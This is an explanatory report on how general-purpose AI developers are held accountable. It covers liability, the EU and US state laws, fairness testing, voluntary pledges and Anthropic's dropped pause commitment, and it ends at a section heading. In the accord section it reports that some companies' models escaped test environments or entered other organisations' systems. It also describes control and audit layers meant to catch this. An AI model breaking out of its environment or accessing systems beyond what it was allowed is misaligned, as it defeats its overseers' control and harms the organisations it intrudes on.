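# How developers of general-purpose AI hold themselves accountable: ethical guidelines, impact assessments, audits and liability

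## What accountability means for a developer of general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build it into many different products. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the best-known kind. The company that trains such a model and makes it available is its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest developers. A company or person that builds the model into a product, or uses it on other people, is a deployer. Developers publish ethical guidelines, assess a model's likely effects before release, let outsiders test it, investigate incidents and sometimes promise to cover losses, although at first no law required them to do so. People commonly call all of this accountability, but some of it amounts to little more than publishing a document.

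### The four parts

Accountability was known as a vague term long before AI companies adopted it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His narrower definition, written with European Union institutions in mind, describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His later *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people mean when they praise an organisation as open and responsible. Companies that call themselves accountable usually mean the virtue, but outsiders can check the mechanism far more easily.

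Four questions define the accountability mechanism for an AI developer: who answers, to whom, by what standard, and with what consequence. These questions adapt Bovens's list, which covers the forum, the actor, the conduct at issue and why the actor feels bound to explain it. Bovens leaves the standard mostly implicit, noting that different forums apply different criteria. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes the standard explicitly, saying that accountability involves formulating norms for conduct and applying them.

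*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the definition of accountability to AI. A forum asks for information, discusses it and can impose a sanction. Kun sometimes writes of sanctioning the AI itself, but a model has no money or career to lose. In his working definition, the forum questions a responsible party, which in this report is the developer.

Courts, regulators, auditors, parliaments and professional tribunals can all serve as the forum. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though they need not follow in every case. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. The consequence can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose it. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to change, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's findings can put pressure on the minister.

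### When a company sets the standard and judges itself

A developer might write its own safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Its staff run the tests, its executives read the results and decide on release, and the company posts a summary on its website. This arrangement has an actor and some explanation, but no outside forum. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, not a form of it, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. The company also wrote the standard it has to meet, and can rewrite it. The only consequences are any bad press, lost customers or staff resignations that follow.

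Accountability can work better inside the company. A manager who ignores the framework may have to answer to a board that can dismiss her. That holds her accountable to the firm without making the firm accountable to anyone else.

Bovens treats voluntary audits as a self-imposed obligation, which can qualify as accountability. Whether a company chose the duty matters less than whether it can back out once the questions become awkward. An outside evaluator with a secure right to publish is a forum with some weight even if it cannot fine anyone, since investors and legislators can act on what it publishes. If the company can suppress the findings, the evaluator is more like a consultant.

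An outside standard is harder to bring in than an outside forum. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe the usual cycle of safety engineering, in which engineers look for sources of risk and choose measures against them, and then someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They call that decision arguably the most difficult step because it mixes technical and moral judgement, and they argue that neither the safety team nor its management should make the moral judgement alone. In a mature industry, engineers can often look up the acceptable limit in a standard that legislators have approved, but developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI cannot. Those who write their own thresholds do so partly because others have not set them, but that does not make the practice adequate.

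### Why general-purpose models are harder to answer for

A single-purpose system gives a forum something definite to judge. A bank's credit-scoring model scores loan applications, and a regulator can ask how often the scores are wrong and whether they are wrong more often for some applicants than for others. A general-purpose model has no short list of tasks. The same model may draft a lease and advise on a drug dose, and its developer may learn of a use only after something has gone wrong. The developer can test for harms it thinks of, but courts tend to ask which harms it ought to have thought of, and that is open to argument.

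Deployers stand between the developer and the model's users. Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish the upstream provider, which develops the model, from the downstream provider, which puts a product containing it on the market. Neither has all the information about how the model was built and how it is used. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, while the deployer knows who the users are, what instructions it gave the model and whether a human checks the output.

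The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described much of this trouble in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, using among other cases the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She named four barriers to accountability:

- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a computer system that no one of them seems to be the author of the harm. With a general-purpose model the hands include data suppliers, several training teams, the deployer's programmers and the user who typed the question.
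- **Bugs.** Makers come to treat errors as a natural hazard of software. Language models invite the same attitude towards invented facts.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, and the inquiry stops there. A model that produces fluent explanations of its own conduct makes this easier.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim full property rights in software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does, a habit that survives in AI developers' contracts.

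Bovens also discusses the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible. One remedy he describes is to hold the organisation to account as a single body, so that the forum need not work out which official did what. This works within one company but helps much less when several companies are involved, because each can blame another.

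### From developer to deployer to injured person

Suppose a developer sells access to its model over the internet. A pharmacy chain builds the model into an app that answers customers' questions about medicines. A customer asks whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner, the app wrongly tells her she can, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

She has dealt only with the pharmacy. She probably does not know which model the app runs on, and she has no contract with the model's developer. The pharmacy can say that it did not train the model and had no way to inspect it, while the developer can say that it never chose this use, and perhaps that its terms told deployers to have a professional check medical advice. Both may be right. What she can recover depends on which kind of liability (the legal duty to compensate for harm) a court applies.

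Under **negligence**, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Against the pharmacy, she might point to the lack of any check by a pharmacist. Against the developer, she would need to know what it tested and what it knew about dangerous drug advice, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files.

Under **strict liability**, she would still have to prove that the app's answer caused the bleeding, but the developer would owe her the same amount however diligently it had tested. Courts in the United States have traditionally reserved this rule for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain dangerous even when done carefully.

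**Product liability** makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw in an individual item, a flawed design or a missing warning. People often describe product liability as strict, but American courts generally judge designs and warnings by tests close to negligence. They also have not settled whether a model that customers access over the internet is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

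### What is compulsory in December 2026

Statutes now supply some of the missing parts. The three American state laws, from California, New York and Illinois, share most of their wording (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). All three cover "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put their heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table leaves out voluntary public pledges such as the White House accord.

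| Law | Compulsory | Still a choice | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data. Models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations): evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity, reports of serious incidents | Signing the EU's code of practice, one route to compliance | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
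| California SB 53 | Published safety framework; report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Where to set risk thresholds; whether to hire outside auditors | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar framework and model reports; incident reports within 72 hours; registration with the state | As in California | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
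| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, 72-hour incident reports, whistleblower protection and registration, plus a yearly independent audit | Where to set risk thresholds; which qualified auditor to hire | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act twice. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the original became law on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

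In all three states a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, which makes a voluntary document binding, with the state attorney general as the forum. However, the developer still largely sets the standard. Each act lists the topics a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The risk of a fine gives developers some reason to make their commitments vague. The fine is also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test.

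Accountability also requires someone to detect breaches, and the law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer set sensible thresholds.

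The 10²⁶ threshold may also miss a good deal, because it measures the computing used to make a model, including later fine-tuning, rather than what the model can do. If a developer reaches the same abilities with less computing than the threshold, it has no duty to publish a report when it releases the model. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

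The three state laws offer little help to the woman with the blood thinner. They define catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An injury to one person can be a reportable incident, for instance when a developer loses control of a model, but a wrong answer about a painkiller is not. The pharmacy has no duties under the RAISE Act either, because companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, but reporting the incident to a regulator does not compensate her for her hospital bill.

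She cannot use the state acts to sue. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California leaves penalties to its attorney general but does not expressly bar private suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three acts preserve duties under other law, so she can still bring claims for negligence or product liability. New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue, after a catastrophe or critical incident, that some other person or factor was responsible.

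Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September 2026 draft of a Senate bill, then still under negotiation, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The duty of care would hold developers to a general standard that they do not write themselves, which the state acts largely avoid imposing.

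## Turning ethical guidelines into decisions inside a company

Years before legislators set duties for AI developers, companies were writing their own ethical principles, as were governments, charities and professional bodies. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had issued 19, and government agencies 18.

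Most of the 84 documents name the same few values. Transparency appears in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47, but no principle appears in all of them. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These principles name similar values: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability.

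The counts overstate how much the documents agree. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. On transparency, for example, some recommended that companies disclose source code, and others that they disclose a system's limits or how it used data. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while private companies mostly suggested technical solutions. An instruction to be fair gives an engineer little help in deciding whether to release a model.

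### From a principle to a release decision

Suppose a developer is about to release a language model and knows that recruitment software companies will use it to summarise job applications. The developer's published principles include fairness. To apply that principle, it has to define a specific requirement and a test with a pass mark. It also has to make someone responsible for the test, let the result affect the release, and keep a record. The figures below are invented.

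Fairness here could mean that the summary stays the same whatever the applicant's sex or ethnicity, if the qualifications are the same. It could also mean that the summary is equally accurate for everyone, so that the model does not omit a nurse's licence more often when she writes in her second language. Or it could mean that employers interview similar shares of each group. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, which is why fairness has competing formulas. Interview rates depend on employers whose decisions the developer never sees, so the developer instead requires that the summaries not omit relevant qualifications more often for women than for men, or for one ethnic group than for another.

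Deciding what a principle requires in practice is partly a moral choice. Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that each step from a principle to a requirement needs its own justification, because wide agreement on a principle does not mean agreement on any one interpretation of it.

The developer takes 5,000 applications and makes two versions of each, identical except that the name and pronouns suggest a man in one and a woman in the other. The model summarises all 10,000. Reviewers read the summaries with names and pronouns removed and count how often a relevant qualification is missing. Before the test, the developer writes down the pass mark, which requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the men's and women's rates to be below 2 percentage points.

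If the model leaves something out of 4.0% of the men's summaries and 5.5% of the women's, the measured gap is 1.5 points, which is within the 2-point limit. But the model fails, because the interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.3 points if the two sets are treated as independent samples. The test changes only names, so it doesn't cover other signs of gender, such as a women's college or a career break. The developer would need further versions for those, and for ethnicity, age and disability.

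Setting the pass mark first matters because teams can otherwise choose the metrics that favor their model. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In one of those studies, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair. Standard toolkits are also poorly suited to testing general-purpose AI, since their makers designed them for models that sort cases into categories rather than write text.

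One named person should be answerable for the test, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. Studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that companies in finance, healthcare and human resources often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to people with the expertise to do it. Companies also have to divide responsibility among themselves. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each company take on the risk work for which it has much better information or capability than the others. Under that rule, the developer tests the summaries, and the recruitment company, which can see who gets an interview, tests the outcomes.

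A failed test has to have consequences. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* asks developers to work out when they would not release a model. It comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The guidance also asks for reviewers from several disciplines where a use could affect someone's life opportunities, as screening job applications can.

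The developer could retrain the model and test it again. It could release the model but forbid its use in recruitment, which helps only if the developer enforces the ban. Or it could release the model despite the test result, in which case a senior executive should sign the exception and give reasons. There will be strong pressure to release a general-purpose model anyway, because recruitment is one use among thousands and few companies would hold back the whole model for it.

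The developer keeps a record of the requirement, the test, the result, the decision and the name of whoever made it. Barrett and colleagues would also include the options the developer considered and its reasons for choosing among them. Without dated records, nobody can later tell whether the developer set its pass mark before or after seeing the results.

### What NIST and ISO add

Companies can base this process on the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups the work into four functions: Govern (policies and roles), Map (finding the risks in context), Measure (testing) and Manage (deciding whether to reduce, avoid or accept a risk). In the recruitment example, the developer notices during mapping that employers will use its model on job applications.

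Barrett and colleagues adapted NIST's framework to general-purpose models. Their minimum steps include setting limits on acceptable risk and checking the risk work before each major decision to proceed with development or release. NIST advises companies to stop developing and deploying a system that poses a catastrophic risk until they can manage that risk. But it lets companies decide how much risk to tolerate, so a developer that follows the framework still has to choose and defend its own 2-point limit.

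ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside bodies can certify a company against it. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) compares it to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which does not specify what any particular product must do. A certificate is evidence that the company has policies, assigned roles and a working process for handling AI risks, but not that a given model passed a given test. The developer in the example could hold a valid certificate and still release a summariser that fails its fairness test, as long as the developer followed its own procedure for accepting the risk. Certification is also not enough to show compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

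Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a certified start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. In November 2025, eight of them spent 90 minutes working through 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. They welcomed the requirement to log what the system does, because logs would help them trace errors that customers reported. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as a lot of effort for little benefit. Seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. Afterwards the company added the resulting actions as tickets in its ordinary project software, so they became part of the developers' daily work. The start-up was already certified when Jarvers, its AI governance officer, found that he was doing most of the governance work alone. Because the study covered one small company and Jarvers worked there, the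 results may not carry over to a large developer.

### Whether codes change what developers do

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, publishes a code of ethics as a basis for decisions in computing. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran an experiment to test whether the code affects people's decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

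Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. In one, they chose between copying data to a personal drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Among professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code chose to stay late (41 of 49), as did 84% of those who had not (47 of 56).

The study measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. It had about 50 professionals in each group, so by a rough calculation it could reliably detect only shifts of at least 25 to 30 percentage points on a dilemma that split respondents evenly. The comparison group was also told that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics.

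A news story may have influenced students more than the code of ethics did. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that cheated emissions tests. The 19 students who mentioned the scandal were less willing than the others to write such software (p = 0.013), and none said they would. But this comparison was not randomized, so students who followed the news may have differed from the others in other ways.

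Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of codes of ethics in other occupations, which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and built it into its culture. An AI developer can enforce its guidelines by setting a pass mark that can delay a launch.

Interviews suggest why companies struggle to turn ethical guidelines into decisions. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes ethics staff at technology companies who rely on persuasion and personal standing because they have no formal authority over products. Pressing ethical concerns can put them at high personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised groups. A product manager quoted in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) complained that promotions and rewards are "very tied to shipping stuff". *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) found a similar preference for speed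 and measurable results among AI practitioners in a range of roles and industries, and attributed ethical failures more to such pressures than to individual indifference.

The review by Deng and colleagues gives a more hopeful account, though the same complaint recurs. In early studies, many practitioners said they had never tested for fairness, or had done so only after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, many have described established procedures, specialist jobs and checks that begin when a team first defines the problem. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 find the available guidance too general to apply. Nearly all of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft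 Research.

Companies describe their own programmes more favourably. *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data policy think tank, draws on interviews with 20 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. They reported commitment from senior leaders, ethics training, risk assessments and procedures for acting on audit findings. CIPL chose organisations that had already shown a commitment to responsible AI, and most of its evidence comes from their own accounts, so the report is a better guide to what a programme can contain than to whether one works.

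### The charge of ethics washing

Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, and Mittelstadt argues against relying on them by comparing AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first, while AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has long-standing professional norms, revised after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and committees and boards that turn principles into decisions on particular cases. A negligent doctor can lose her licence or face a malpractice suit, whereas a software engineer expelled by the ACM can usually keep working. Mittelstadt argues that, under these conditions, a developer gives up nothing by signing a code with no enforceable duties and may improve its reputation at once. Among other remedies, he suggests licensing the developers of high-risk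 systems.

The legal part of this argument is weaker than it was in 2019, because some developers now face fines. But the American state acts focus on catastrophic risk and would not cover a model that leaves out women's qualifications, although discrimination law might still apply to the employer that used it.

Critics speak of "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical language to look responsible, or to keep regulators away, without changing much of what it does. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn goes further and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless, because people dispute what the principles mean, the industry around them largely ignores ethics, and nothing happens to those who break them.

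Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, offers a less cynical explanation. A company may set up ethical oversight in good faith, only for it to lose influence as competition shortens deadlines and limits reviewers to giving advice. He applies the idea to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but he relies on company documents, public statements and reports, which reveal little about how any of these companies made a particular release decision.

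In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) accepts that ethics washing is a real problem but warns against dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse its vocabulary. Ethical reasoning can also lead to the conclusion that self-regulation is not enough. Other defenders of guidelines grant that many are vague, but think this is because the guidelines are immature and that better drafting can fix it. The spread of routine fairness testing gives this view some support. A written code can also give an employee grounds to refuse an order. Mittelstadt sees some hope in Google employees' protests over the company's work for the Pentagon, but he finds it unacceptable for the public to have to depend on employees' convictions.

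Whether a company is ethics washing depends partly on its motives, which outsiders can rarely determine. Its release records would be better evidence because they would show whether a failed test had ever delayed a launch or changed a product, but companies usually keep those records private.

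## Public pledges: what companies promise, how far they keep it and when it binds them

Outsiders rarely see why a developer released a model, but they can read its public promises. Since 2023, governments have persuaded AI developers to sign a series of joint pledges, five of which are compared in the table. The row on the 2023 commitments follows *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). The Seoul row draws partly on ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, the 2026 accord row on Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and the last row on The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

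| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadline | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 by July 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Have insiders and outsiders try to make models misbehave; protect models from theft; share information about risks; report publicly on abilities and limits | None; the promises last until regulation covers the same issues | No penalty, no monitoring |
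| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Publish how they measure severe risks; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot sufficiently reduce | Frameworks due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | No penalty |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the riskiest models, a safety framework and reports to the regulator | Follows the dates in the AI Act | The AI Act's duties and fines apply whether or not a company signs |
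| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Four layers of controls and audits | None reported | No new legal duty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | None | No penalty reported |

The White House commitments of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could sign without committing to much. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than the best one the company had already made.

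The EU code is the only one of the five backed by a regulator. A developer that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

### The accord's four layers

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a summit on AI safety. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" on the same day. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

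1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
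3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes a separate assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the people running the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The passage about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI admitted that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems.

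In principle, this is better than a company assessing itself, since it involves an outsider and directors who can dismiss managers. But the auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intends, so a developer with weak monitoring for chemical threats could pass if the monitoring ran as designed. As reported, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers sends them to the public or to a government. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which might eventually give auditors common criteria.

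Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn its four layers into law later.

### How far companies kept earlier pledges

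Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They split the commitment to protect model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model) into three indicators, which cover cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

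The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed last, earned four points (13%).

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped to sell the product. All 16 reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The average for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made content was 92%, but this overstates how well companies did, because those that made no audio or image models mostly got the points automatically.

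These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have done more than it disclosed. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Other scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

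The study also cannot show that signing changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments.

The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the pairs, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, since companies earned about half the points. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main source of the disagreement. For example, one commitment has companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

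The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices, whether or not the companies promised them. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the published grades overall and for the two areas most relevant to pledges.

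| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

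Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives some reasons to treat the grades with caution. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of action against catastrophic risk, so a panel with other views might have graded differently. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, which may explain some of their low marks. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use the models.

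Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In July 2026 the institute reported that the company, now called Z.ai, still had not published one, a finding that doesn't depend on anyone's grading.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came near specified danger thresholds. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Anthropic's retreat drew the most attention, partly because Anthropic had been the first to make such a promise.

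### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly, and the third was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards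 alone. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that the highest level of protection against theft of model weights is "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Under the new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. The stronger safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were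 safe.

The policy still provides for delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained that risk, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. It had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May 2026.

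Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change, which he led at Anthropic. He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The previous version did say that if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided that it admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

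Anthropic's staff had given many people a different impression. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, a critic, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies as Oliver Habryka, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people relied on these assurances. He considers a clause for emergencies very different from a policy of holding back only if everyone relevant does the same. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly before it had to break the old rule, but concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the misleading impression, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

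Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but now accept it, with reservations. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the open explanation to a promise the company would not have kept. They also think the old commitment had some value even if a pause was unlikely, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They expect that a risk report in which the company admits unacceptable danger and then justifies deployment will not provoke the same reaction. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to reverse the change.

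### Why a company defects when rivals do not sign

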